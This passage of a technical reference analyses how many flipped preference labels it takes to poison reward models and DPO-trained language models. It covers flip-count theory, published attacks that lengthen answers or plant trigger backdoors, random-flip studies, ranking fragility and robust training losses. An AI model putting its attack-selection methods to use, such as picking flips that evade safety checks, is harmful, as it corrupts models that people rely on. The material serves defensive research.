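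### The assumptions under full fine-tuning

The fixed-feature calculation assumes that the feature map is known and constant, that the reward is linear in the features, that the loss has a single minimum, that training reaches it, and that the attacker knows all this. The assumption about the attacker is fairly safe for a defender, because an attacker with the wrong feature map picks less effective flips, so the minimum calculated for a fully informed attacker is still a lower bound. If any of the other assumptions fails, the true number of flips may be higher or lower than the calculated one.

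A reward model remains linear in whatever features its final layer receives, even while those features change. DPO on a real language model is not linear even if the features stay fixed. A language model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Let $h_k$ be the hidden vector that the network computes just before the $k$-th token $y_k$, and let $u_v$ be the output vector for token $v$. Then

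$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_k \Big( u_{y_k} \cdot h_k - \log \sum_v e^{u_v \cdot h_k} \Big).$$

In a log-linear policy, both responses to a prompt share one normalising term, which cancels when DPO subtracts one log-probability from the other. Here every token has its own normalising term, which depends on the text before it. Once the two responses diverge, these terms no longer cancel, so the margin is nonlinear in the output vectors even if training doesn't change the hidden vectors.

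*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary reward models with the implicit rewards that DPO uses. Both were trained on the same preference data, starting from the same six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The ordinary reward models were usually more accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, while the implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to the implicit reward's dependence on individual tokens. Raising the implicit reward of one response may leave the reward of a differently worded equivalent unchanged, or even lower it. A flip count based on the hidden vectors of whole responses may therefore be suitable for an ordinary reward model but wrong for DPO on the same data.

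In the length example, the loss no longer has a single minimum if the reward is $ab$ times length and training adjusts both $a$ and $b$. Here $b$ rescales the feature and $a$ weights the result, which makes this about the smallest model with a learned feature. The loss depends only on the product $ab$, so infinitely many pairs of values are equally good. After 61 chosen flips, the best product is slightly negative. But if training starts from $a = b = 0.5$ and takes small gradient steps, both factors receive identical updates, stay equal and shrink towards zero. Their product never becomes negative, so the flips erase the preference for length without reversing it. From an unequal start, such as $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.4$, the product can become negative, which reverses the preference. Kusaka and colleagues note more generally that with learned features, an attack's success may depend on the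 starting values and the learning algorithm.

The training loss of a flexible network may have no minimum. If the network can rank every pair in agreement with its label, scaling up the rewards always lowers the loss further, so training ends when the developer stops it.

### Why a flip's effect depends on the current weights

In log-linear DPO, each flip shifts the gradient by a constant vector. In an appendix to their paper on attacks, Yang and colleagues derive the equivalent for any differentiable policy. Let $W$ stand for all the trainable weights, and let $q(W)$ be the log-probability ratio of the preferred response $y$ minus that of the rejected response $z$. The gradients of the pair's loss under its original and reversed labels are $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta q)\nabla q$ and $\beta\,\sigma(\beta q)\nabla q$. Because $\sigma(t) + \sigma(-t) = 1$, they differ by

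$$\beta \nabla q(W) = \beta\big(\nabla \log \pi_W(y \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_W(z \mid x)\big).$$

For a log-linear policy, $\nabla q$ is the feature difference, which never changes. In a neural network, $\nabla q$ changes whenever $W$ does. In the two-factor length model, flipping the label of a pair with length difference $d$ shifts the slope for $a$ by $bd$ and the slope for $b$ by $ad$. A flip therefore has seven times as much effect on the gradient at $a = b = 0.7$ as at $a = b = 0.1$, and no effect when $a = b = 0$.

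Yang and colleagues describe three obstacles to extending their analysis to learned features. First, computing the vectors $\nabla q$ takes a separate backward pass through the network for each pair. Second, flips that cancel the gradient at the target weights make the target a stationary point, but the loss may be lower elsewhere and training may never reach the target. Third, without strong convexity, which guarantees a minimum amount of curvature everywhere, a small leftover gradient no longer implies that the trained weights are close to the target.

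The condition is still necessary, whether or not the loss is convex. Training can settle at a given set of weights only if the gradient there is zero, so the flips must cancel the original gradient there. A defender who computes the vectors at the target weights can use their lengths to find a lower bound on the number of flips needed. However, the bound covers only those exact weights, and a large network can behave in nearly the same way with many other weights.

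Little is known about how far the vectors drift in practice. In work on robust DPO, Yang and colleagues tested a very small nonlinear policy, with eight hidden units on top of 32 frozen features, on 6,000 pairs from the Stanford data. They flipped 30% of the labels and ranked all pairs by how much a flip would shift the gradient. At the start of training, the top 30% of the ranking contained 40.9% of the flipped pairs. They then recomputed the ranking every 500 steps, and in the last of the 20 rankings the top 30% contained between 41.5% and 45.8% of the flipped pairs, depending on the training method. By this indirect measure, the ranking changed only modestly. The vectors could drift much more in a language model that also retrains the layers below.

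When the developer trains a separate reward model, the same derivation gives a flip's effect on the gradient of that model, but the developer then trains a language model against the reward. Yang and colleagues point out that the final policy depends on the optimiser, the penalty for drifting from the reference model and the kind of policy, so a bound on the reward model does not automatically apply to the final policy.

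### Richer features and learned features

Two results by Kusaka and colleagues seem to conflict. By Proposition 4, richer fixed features never lower the number of flips needed to reach a given target reward. This might suggest that a network that learns its features is even harder to attack, since it can represent more than any one fixed set. But Theorem 6, which gives the minimum number of flips for learned features, requires the altered labels to satisfy only one equation.

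Because the loss may have several minima, Kusaka and colleagues relax the definition of success to require only that training could produce the target reward. Formally, the final layer must be at its optimum for some feature map that can express the target. The target's own feature map qualifies, so the minimum under the relaxed definition is no higher than the fixed-feature minimum calculated with the target's features (Proposition 5).

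Theorem 6 uses the least demanding feature map, whose only feature is the target reward itself. If $t_i$ is the target's reward margin for pair $i$, the altered labels $\theta_i$ only have to satisfy

$$\sum_i \theta_i t_i = \sum_i \sigma(t_i)\, t_i.$$

Every other qualifying feature map implies this equation too, because a final layer can always scale the whole reward up or down, and at its optimum no rescaling lowers the loss. The fewest flips that satisfy the equation are therefore a lower bound for all of them. (The last sentence of the published proof has this inequality backwards, but the steps before it establish the lower bound.)

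The two results are consistent because they compare different things. Proposition 4 adds features and holds them fixed, while Theorem 6 takes the minimum number of flips over feature maps. By Proposition 4, the smallest feature map that can still express the target needs the fewest flips.

The drop can be large. Another hypothetical dataset has 1,000 pairs. In 500 of them, the responses differ only in length, by 1, and annotators preferred the longer one in 300. In the other 500, only one response contains a list, and annotators preferred it in 450. A reward model with these two features learns a weight of 0.41 on length and 2.20 on lists. The attacker wants to reverse the length weight and keep the list weight.

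With fixed features, this takes 100 flips among the length pairs, so that the longer response wins 200 times instead of 300. Under the single equation, the sum on the left only has to rise by $100 \times 0.41 = 41$. Changing a label from "no list" to "list" raises it by 2.20, so 19 of these flips are enough, without changing any of the length pairs.

Those 19 flips would not make a real network prefer short answers. The labels still favour the longer response by 300 to 200, so any network that can adjust how it treats length separately will lower its loss by favouring longer answers again. The equation balances only because the map has one feature, which prevents the two preferences from changing separately.

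Kusaka and colleagues warn that Theorem 6 may be too conservative for planning a defence. Training may reach a different reward function that also minimises the loss, it may stop before reaching a minimum, or the network may be unable to produce the required feature map. The list example adds another reason. When training adjusts the whole network, the loss must also be flat with respect to the weights that compute the features, and the relaxed problem leaves out these conditions. Making training settle at a particular set of weights therefore takes at least as many flips as the fixed-feature calculation gives for the features those weights compute. Proposition 5's upper limit does not apply when these conditions are included.

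### When the starting features are a good approximation

A network that barely moves during training behaves almost like a model with fixed features. For weights $W$ near the starting weights $W_0$, its output $f$ is roughly

$$f_W(x) \approx f_{W_0}(x) + \nabla f_{W_0}(x) \cdot (W - W_0),$$

which is linear in the change to the weights. The features are now the gradients at the start of training, and each flip again shifts the gradient of the loss by a constant vector.

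Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* when this approximation is accurate. They add a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|W - W_0\|^2$ to the loss and bound how far the weights can move from their starting values $W_0$ by training time $t$. The bound is proportional to $(1 - e^{-\lambda t})/\lambda$, which never exceeds $1/\lambda$. Without the penalty, it grows in proportion to $t$. They also bound the gap between the predictions of the real network and its linear approximation, but that bound keeps growing with training time even when the penalty is strong. A stronger penalty may also keep the network so close to its starting point that it learns the task less well.

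This support is only partial for preference training. The proofs assume a squared-error loss, whereas preference training uses a logistic one, and the experiments by Rahimi Afzal and colleagues use low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Standard DPO does not penalize distance from the starting weights. Its $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in the relative probabilities of responses. A low learning rate and a few passes through the data probably keep the network close to its starting weights in many cases, but nothing guarantees it.

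Even if the linear approximation were perfect, the number of flips would change, because each trainable weight now supplies one feature. Llama-2-7B has about 7 billion weights, compared with 4,096 features in its last hidden vector. With far more features than preference pairs, the feature differences are probably linearly independent, so no other set of labels produces exactly the same model. Reducing the number of flips would then require accepting a similar model instead of an identical one.

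### Testing the calculation on language models

Kusaka and colleagues tested how well the fixed-feature solution works when DPO trains the whole network. They used Phi-3.5-mini (3,072 features), Llama-2-7B (4,096) and Llama-2-13B (5,120), with three preference datasets: Social-Reasoning-RLHF (3,820 pairs), PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907) and HH-RLHF (160,800). They always started from RLHFPoison, the attack that lengthens outputs, with 5% of the training labels flipped. They ran the convex programme on features from the untrained model, treating them as fixed, and rounded the solution to whole flips. They then trained each model with DPO for three passes at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

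The programme found no savings on the smallest dataset. After setting aside a fifth of the pairs for testing, Kusaka and colleagues had about 3,056 left for training, which is fewer than the number of features in even the smallest model. Results for the other two datasets are below. The length figures are the average increase in output length over the same model trained on the original labels.

| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Reduction in flips | Extra length, RLHFPoison | Extra length, fewer flips |
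|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7B | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13B | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13B | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

The share of flipped labels falls from 5% to between 3.5% and 4.6%. The reductions vary with the number of pairs per feature, as the fixed-feature theory predicts. They provide little evidence about learned features, because the programme produces the reductions before any training.

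The last two columns test whether the calculation holds. If the starting features had stayed fixed and rounding had no effect, the two sets of labels would have produced the same model and the same extra length. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the extra length was nearly the same for the two smaller models, but the 13B model's outputs became longer with fewer flips. On HH-RLHF, the extra length shrank for all three models. Phi-3.5-mini lost about half of it, far more than the standard errors of about 2 percentage points could explain. The drops for the two Llama models were smaller than the standard errors of their original results (36 and 55 points), so they could be chance.

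The reduction in flips is hard to interpret because Kusaka and colleagues do not report what happens when RLHFPoison itself flips the smaller number of labels. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the attack used 30% fewer flips but added 51% less length to the answers, and leaving out some of the original flips might have preserved more of that length. The experiments show that flips chosen with the starting features can still lengthen a fully trained model's answers, but not that the calculated number is close to the minimum for that model, because nobody searched for smaller sets of flips that exploit the way its features change.

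### Guarantees and estimates

For a reward model, the status of each result depends on which layers the developer trains.

| Result | Final layer only, trained to its optimum | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Labels with the same $s$ produce the same model | Guarantee | Estimate |
| Minimum flips for one target, from the convex programme | Guarantee, as a lower bound on whole flips | Estimate if based on the starting features |
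| Bounds from the size and direction of each flip's gradient shift | Guarantee | Guarantee only for settling at one exact set of weights, with the shifts computed there |
| Minimum flips under Theorem 6's single equation | Guarantee, but usually weak | Guarantee if the final layer reaches its optimum |

A developer who needs a guarantee for a reward model can therefore freeze the features and train only the final layer, though this would probably make the model less accurate. The developer still has to check the language model trained against that reward separately. Freezing the hidden vectors doesn't give the same guarantee for DPO, because the normalising terms keep the margin nonlinear. Low-rank adaptation doesn't give it either, because the matrices it adds change the hidden vectors.

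With full fine-tuning, the fixed-feature count is best treated as a prediction and tested by retraining on altered labels. If a retrained model shows the unwanted change after 3% of its labels are flipped, the minimum share of flips needed in that training setup is at most 3%. If it doesn't, flipping a different 3% might still have caused the change.

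## How many flips changed models in experiments

Retraining a model on altered labels tests whether a given number of flips changes it, without any assumption about features. Researchers have published such tests since 2023, with reported shares ranging from 0.3% of the labels to almost a third. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers altered, how they picked the pairs and what they counted as a change. Each successful attack gives only an upper limit on the number of flips needed.

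### Labels alone, or labels and text

Experiments that changed only labels give the closest figures for how many flips it takes to change a model. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped labels to move one response up or down a reward model's ranking. In *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Wang, Wu and colleagues introduced RankPoison, the length attack that Kusaka and colleagues call RLHFPoison and used as their starting point. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped labels at random to see how much of the original signal survived.

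Other experiments changed text as well. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors, behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger, using pairs with both a trigger in the prompt and a flipped label. Wu and colleagues also class Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) as prompt manipulation. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner and colleagues added whole pairs.

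| Study | Model and data | Goal | Pairs altered | Selection | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B reward model, 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF | Raise or lower one response | About 90 labels (0.3%) | Similar to the target | Success rate of 100% |
| Wu and colleagues | The same, followed by RLHF | Make the language model choose one response | About 300 labels (1%) | Similar to the target | Success rate rises from under 1% to 93% |
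| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B with RLHF, 330,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF | Longer answers | About 16,500 labels (5%) | Large length difference, small effect on safety | Average answer grows from 63 to 86 tokens |
| Wu | DeBERTa-v3-base reward model, 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF | None | About 26,200 labels (16.3%) | Random | Reward margin halves |
| Wu | Gemma-2-2B reward model, same data | None | About 52,400 labels (32.6%) | Random | Reward margin halves |
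| Pathmanathan and colleagues | 7B models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with DPO | Harmful answers after a trigger | 0.5% of pairs, labels and prompts | Chosen | Backdoor works |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Reward models, two public datasets | Favour mentions of a chosen entity | Added pairs equal to 1% and 4.6% | Written for the purpose | Planted kind of response wins 80–95% of comparisons |

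Flipping 0.5% of labels, the figure for the backdoor, can't be assumed to change how a model behaves on ordinary prompts, where flipped labels must first cancel honest ones. In the length example, that alone took 60 flips. If no honest pair contains the trigger, there are no honest labels about harmful answers after it, so the altered pairs alone determine the direction of the learned preference. Adding more of them only makes that preference stronger.

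Pathmanathan and colleagues contrast their 0.5% for DPO with at least 4% for methods based on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used to tune a language model against a reward model. Wang and colleagues suggest that attacks on PPO may be weaker because altered labels directly affect only the reward model, which then influences the language model in a second stage of training. But both figures are for backdoors, so they do not show that it takes fewer plain flips to change a model trained with DPO than one trained with PPO.

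In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues extended this kind of test to 22 models and eight scenarios. In some, the altered pairs teach a model to mention a brand or a political figure, and in others they make it less helpful or harmless when a trigger appears. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, reports in its vulnerability database that 3% to 5% of the pairs were altered.

Later papers often quote these rates together. *SAFER* (2025), which studies safety features in reward models, cites the 0.5% for DPO and the 0.3% from Wu and colleagues in consecutive sentences. The 0.5% is for a backdoor with altered prompts, and the 0.3% is for moving one response in a ranking.

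### One response or a general tendency

Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both started from LLaMA-7B and used harmlessness labels from PKU-SafeRLHF. Wu's group needed to flip 0.3% of the labels, while Wang's needed to flip at least 3%. Their different goals explain much of the difference.

To test promotion, Wu and colleagues chose as their target the response that a reward model trained on clean labels scored lowest. They measured success as the share of other responses in the data that the target outscored after retraining. About 90 flips moved it from the bottom of the ranking to the top, and the same number moved the highest-scoring response to the bottom. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs barely changed. They ran this experiment only once because it required so much computation, so the result doesn't show how much the number of flips needed varies between training runs.

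Wu and colleagues attribute the low number to repetition in the data. The dataset draws on a limited set of prompts and responses, so many pairs contain a response identical or very similar to the target. Flipping the labels on those pairs changes the evidence about the target but leaves most other comparisons unchanged. Without such repetition, an attacker would have fewer useful labels to flip and might find the same goal much harder to reach.

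The effect was weaker after RLHF. The clean language model picked a randomly chosen target response less than 1% of the time. Flipping 1% of labels raised the success rate to 93%, flipping 3% raised it to 93.5%, and flipping 5% raised it to 99%.

Wang and colleagues tried to make a model give longer answers to every prompt, a goal to which almost every pair in the dataset is relevant. Flipping 1% of the labels, about 3,300, did not make answers longer. They needed to flip at least 3%, or about 9,900. With 5% flipped, the model gave a longer answer than the clean model to 73% of test prompts, and its average answer was 36% longer.

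The reward model behind those longer answers scored the longer response higher in 50.2% of test pairs, compared with 41.5% for the clean reward model. The attack had removed a preference for short answers without creating one for long answers, and this was enough to lengthen the language model's output considerably. An evaluator who looks only for a reversed preference in the reward model would miss this change.

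In a comparison that Wang and colleagues call "Random Flip", they flipped 5% of all labels, chosen at random from pairs in which annotators had preferred the shorter response. Every flip therefore favoured the longer response, so these are not random flips in the sense of this reference. Average answer length grew by 16%, less than half the increase from the selected flips. One would expect a similar increase from an annotator who always favours longer answers but cannot choose which pairs to label.

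Avoiding side effects also makes an attack less effective. Wang and colleagues flipped only pairs whose reversal would do little damage to the model's safety training. Without that restriction, flipping 5% of labels made answers 84% longer, but 16.7% of answers were harmful, against 9.9% for the restricted attack and 7.4% for the clean model. The 3% minimum therefore applies to an attacker who wants longer answers without being noticed.

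In another version, the researchers used the word "How" as the trigger and flipped labels only on questions that already contained it. They added no text, so the backdoor required only label flips. Answers to questions with the trigger grew 24% longer, but answers to other questions also grew 14% longer. Ordinary annotators had labelled many questions of both kinds, and the model generalised from one kind to the other.

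Wu and colleagues trained two reward models on 4,500 comparisons of product reviews, using fixed text features as input. To succeed completely on a single target, an attack had to flip 10% of the labels for a linear model but 5% for a small neural network. Learning its own features on top of the fixed ones seems to have made the network easier to attack. The network may instead have been better at fitting individual flipped labels, since it fitted all of its clean training labels while the linear model fitted 92%.

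The flip experiments used fairly small models, the largest being the 13-billion-parameter Llama model that Kusaka and colleagues used when they repeated the length attack with DPO. Wu notes that developers typically use reward models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters.

### Random flips that accuracy barely registers

Wu's study, published in March 2026, starts from choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another option. Fifty online participants compared pairs of AI responses and explained some of their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants did not point out the switch in 91% of those cases.

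This result suggests that annotators would rarely notice if faulty or compromised software reversed their labels. It does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the participants had already recorded their real choice. Wu cites one such error, a scoring bug in the widely used preference dataset UltraFeedback. The bug affected the preferred response in nearly half of all examples and went unnoticed until a manual inspection months after release.

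Wu randomly flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, then trained reward models for one pass through the data. He repeated each run with five random seeds for DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 86 million parameters, and three for Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion. He tested all the models on the same 8,552 pairs, whose labels he did not flip.

The main measure was the average reward margin in favour of the preferred response. Wu fitted a curve to the margins at each noise level and found that the margin halves when 16.3% of labels are flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Both figures are interpolations between the levels he tested.

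The Bradley-Terry model gives a rough prediction to compare these with. If a fraction $q$ of labels reverse at random, a response that annotators originally preferred with probability $p$ now wins with probability

$$p' = p(1-2q) + q.$$

A fully fitted reward model has a margin of $\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}$. The margin halves at 25% flips for pairs on which annotators are almost evenly split, at about 19% for pairs on which 90% of them agree, and at about 15% for pairs on which 95% agree. DeBERTa's 16.3% is plausible if the clean model's margins are large. Gemma's 32.6% is above the 25% maximum, so something other than the labels must have slowed the decline, perhaps the optimiser or the short training run.

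Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels in HH-RLHF were wrong before he flipped any, so the share of wrong labels in the altered datasets was higher than the share he flipped.

The damage was hardly visible in pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. This is the usual check on a reward model. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were flipped, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. It fell to chance, a drop of 17.4 points, only at 50%, where the labels no longer contain any information.

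Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and random flips mostly shrink the margin between scores without changing its sign. The length example shows the same effect, because agreement with the original labels stays at 60% until the weight reaches zero. Changes in ranking can also cancel out. At 10% flips, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs (about 970) differently from the clean model. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points, so roughly 520 of these pairs went from right to wrong and 445 from wrong to right.

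Wu did detect the corruption at 10% with a two-sample test, which measures whether two groups of models differ by more than chance would explain. Wu compared the preferences of five models trained with different seeds on altered labels with those of models trained on the original labels, then shuffled the results between the groups 10,000 times to see how often shuffling produced a difference as large as the real one. The difference was significant at the 1% level for every amount of noise.

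McNemar's test, a simpler test that compares two individual models, detected 10% flips in 64% of comparisons and 20% flips in all of them. It uses only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and checks whether the split is too uneven to be chance. Pairwise accuracy is based on the same right-or-wrong results. Developers who rely on accuracy miss the problem mainly because they look at one number by itself. With 8,552 test pairs, that number has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so a drop of 0.9 points is easy to dismiss.

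Both tests need a model trained on labels that the developer knows are clean, so a developer who suspects the whole dataset cannot use them. A significant difference also does not show which of the two datasets is corrupted. The tests are therefore most useful for comparing a new batch of labels with an older, trusted batch on the same prompts.

To test whether the damage affects which responses get chosen, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, let each reward model pick the best, and scored the picks with the clean reward model. With clean labels, the picks scored 0.335 higher than random ones. With 50% of labels flipped, they scored no higher than random ones, although the corrupted reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. Wu did not run full reinforcement learning, where the effect could be larger.

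Wu found that flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins did more damage than flipping the 30% with the largest. Small-margin flips almost destroyed the signal and changed DeBERTa's ranking of 40% of test pairs, while large-margin flips left the signal mostly intact and changed 23%. This conflicts with the fixed-feature calculation, in which a flip moves the label-weighted sum along the direction of the clean reward by exactly the pair's margin, so large-margin flips should do more damage. Wu argues that small-margin pairs contribute disproportionately to what a reward model learns, but the experiment does not test that explanation. The result is a poor basis for deciding which labels to protect until someone replicates it.

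### Removing votes from a ranking

Changing a much smaller percentage of the data can alter rankings of language models. Chatbot Arena, a public website, shows users two anonymous responses to their prompt and asks which is better. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to these votes, giving each language model one score. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing 2 of 57,477 votes (0.003%) changes which language model ranks first.

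The method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the scores to confirm that the order has changed. Removing the reported number of votes is therefore enough to change the order, but removing fewer might be too. The two votes it removed were GPT-4-1106-preview's losses to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those losses, GPT-4-1106-preview moved from second place to first.

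These rankings meet the fixed-feature assumption exactly because fitting the scores never changes the feature differences, which for each vote are 1 for one model, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. Flipping a vote changes the slope by the full feature difference, while dropping it changes the slope by only $1-p$ times that difference, where $p$ is the probability the fitted model gives the recorded winner. In the length example, reversing the weight takes 61 flipped pairs or 121 dropped ones.

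Dropping a surprising vote has nearly the same effect as flipping it. Dropping has 90% of the effect of flipping if the model gave the winner a 10% chance, but only 10% if the model gave the winner a 90% chance. The most influential votes to drop are therefore often upsets, such as the two losses above. Because dropping requires no dishonest annotator, Huang and colleagues treat it as a test of whether a conclusion depends on very few data points.

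They found large differences between datasets, including two from sport. Votes come from people unless the table gives a language model as the judge.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Dropped to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, language model as judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
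| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |
| MT-bench, language model as judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions. Expert annotators cannot be the whole explanation, since MT-bench with a language model as judge is also more robust than any of the crowdsourced arenas. MT-bench also ranks only six models, which probably leaves wider gaps between adjacent models in the ranking.

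These percentages are a poor guide to how many flips it takes to change a trained model. When two leading models are almost tied, a few votes can swap their ranks, just as seven flips would reverse the length preference if annotators had favoured longer responses in 51% of pairs. The swap may make little practical difference because the scores hardly change, whereas making a language model write noticeably longer answers requires a large change in the fitted reward.

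### A fixed count or a fixed share

The experiments do not show whether changing a model trained on a million pairs would take the same number of flipped labels as in Wu and colleagues (90) or the same percentage (0.3%, which would be 3,000 labels). None of the studies varied the size of the dataset while keeping the goal, the model and the kind of data the same.

The closest evidence on whether success takes a fixed number or a fixed share of flips comes from Wu and colleagues, who tested different domains, always trying to promote or demote a single target. Complete success took about 90 flips among 30,000 pairs of language model responses and 225 among 4,500 comparisons of product reviews. The shares, 0.3% and 5%, differ by a factor of 17, but the counts differ by a factor of only 2.5. This fits a fixed count better than a fixed share. But the two cases also use different models and inputs,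 and responses repeat much more in the language data.

The ranking data have a similar limitation. Across the nine datasets, the number of dropped comparisons ranges from 2 to 92 and the share varies by a factor of almost 800, because both depend heavily on how close the top two competitors are.

The fixed-feature calculation suggests that the number of flips needed depends on the goal and on how the dataset grows. Every new pair adds evidence about a general tendency such as length preference, so the number of flips needed to change it stays a fixed share of the dataset, about 6% in the length example.

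The number of flips needed for a narrow goal can stay fixed as the dataset grows. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 pairs concern a particular medicine, and the responses in each pair differ only in whether they recommend it. Annotators preferred the recommendation in 24 pairs and rejected it in 16, so flipping five of the 24 labels reverses the learned preference. If the developer adds 99,000 pairs on other subjects, five flips are still enough, although their share of the dataset falls from 0.5% to 0.005%. If the developer instead collects 100 times as many pairs on every subject, including the medicine, the number of flips needed rises to 401.

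A useful experiment would therefore need to grow the dataset in both ways. Training on random subsets of one large dataset would not be enough, because the number of relevant pairs would shrink along with the total, so even a narrow goal would appear to require flipping a fixed share of the labels.

The same question arises for added pairs. Nika and colleagues analyse how many synthesised pairs an attacker needs to make RLHF or DPO produce a chosen target policy, and they leave label flips to future work. In the length example, the number of added pairs grows linearly with the dataset, even if the attacker can invent responses of any length. Take the mirror-image target, with a weight of −0.47. At that weight, the original 1,000 pairs produce a slope of 120 that the added pairs must cancel. An added pair in which the shorter response wins by a length difference $d$ contributes

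$$d\,\sigma(-0.47d),$$

which is never more than about 0.59. Larger differences stop helping because the target model already predicts the outcome of such pairs almost perfectly. The attacker therefore needs at least 203 added pairs, compared with 120 flips. With 100,000 original pairs in the same proportions, these numbers become about 20,300 and 12,000.

Just reversing the sign of the weight would take only one added pair with a length difference of 121, though the weight would then be only very slightly negative. Someone who can only flip labels cannot add such a pair. This is one reason to keep injection and flip rates separate, even when both grow in proportion to the dataset.

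To estimate how many flips would change a general tendency, a developer can apply a published rate to the whole dataset. For a narrow goal, it is safer to base the estimate on the number of pairs relevant to that goal, because adding unrelated data lowers the percentage of labels an attacker must flip without making the attack harder.

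## Training methods that assume random flips

A developer who expects some wrong labels can change the training loss to allow for them. Most such methods treat the errors as random flips, meaning that each label reverses independently with the same probability $\varepsilon$, which is below one half and known to the developer. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) used these assumptions in *Provably Robust DPO* to derive a corrected loss and a bound on how much reward the trained policy loses.

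In this model, a flip reverses the annotator's choice after it is made, which differs from an honest disagreement. In the length example, annotators preferred the shorter response in 40% of pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model treats those labels as legitimate evidence of a weak preference.

### Deriving the robust loss

Plain DPO makes no allowance for flips, so random ones pull its fitted preference probabilities towards 50%, as *ROPO* (2024) proves.

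Eric Mitchell proposed an early remedy in 2023, called conservative DPO (cDPO). It trains on a weighted average of two losses, with weight $1-\varepsilon$ on the loss under the recorded label and $\varepsilon$ on the loss under the reversed label. Chowdhury and colleagues show that this average is still biased. Flipped labels already pull the probabilities towards 50%, and the averaging pulls them further.

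To remove the bias, one can look for a combination $A\,L(\text{observed}) + B\,L(\text{reversed})$ whose average over the random flips equals the loss on the original label. Call the loss under the original label $L_1$ and the loss under its opposite $L_2$. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the recorded label is the original one and the combination equals $AL_1 + BL_2$. With probability $\varepsilon$ it equals $AL_2 + BL_1$. The average is

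$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)A + \varepsilon B\big]L_1 + \big[\varepsilon A + (1-\varepsilon)B\big]L_2.$$

The first bracket has to be 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives the robust DPO (rDPO) loss of Chowdhury and colleagues:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{observed}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The corrected loss is unbiased by construction, and the same formula works for a separate reward model. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss for the observed label has weight 1.125 and the loss for the reversed label has weight −0.125.

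A simpler form shows what the correction does during training. Let $t$ be the model's margin in favour of the recorded preference. For the logistic loss, $L(\text{reversed}) = L(\text{observed}) + t$, so the robust loss equals

$$L(\text{observed}) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,t.$$

In DPO, each pair's gradient has a weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the model learns the pair. The correction adds a constant to that weight, 0.125 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 2 at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, so training keeps pushing every margin up however well the model already fits the pair. This also increases the gradient from flipped pairs, which points in the wrong direction, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge, but those pairs are in the minority. Like the plain loss, the corrected loss has no minimum if a network can fit every recorded label. The theory avoids this problem by assuming bounded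 parameters.

In the length example, 10% random flips reduce the average slope at zero weight from 60 to 48. Conservative DPO multiplies this slope by 0.8, reducing it to 38.4, while rDPO divides it by 0.8, restoring it to 60. The division also increases chance variation. At 40% flips, rDPO changes the average slope from 12 to 60 and its standard deviation from 11 to 56. The slope still has the wrong sign in about one run in seven, the same as without the correction, because dividing a number by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

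### The bound and its conditions

The guarantee concerns the suboptimality gap, which is the average true reward of the best policy minus that of the trained one. For $n$ features and $N$ pairs, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that with high probability the gap is at most of order

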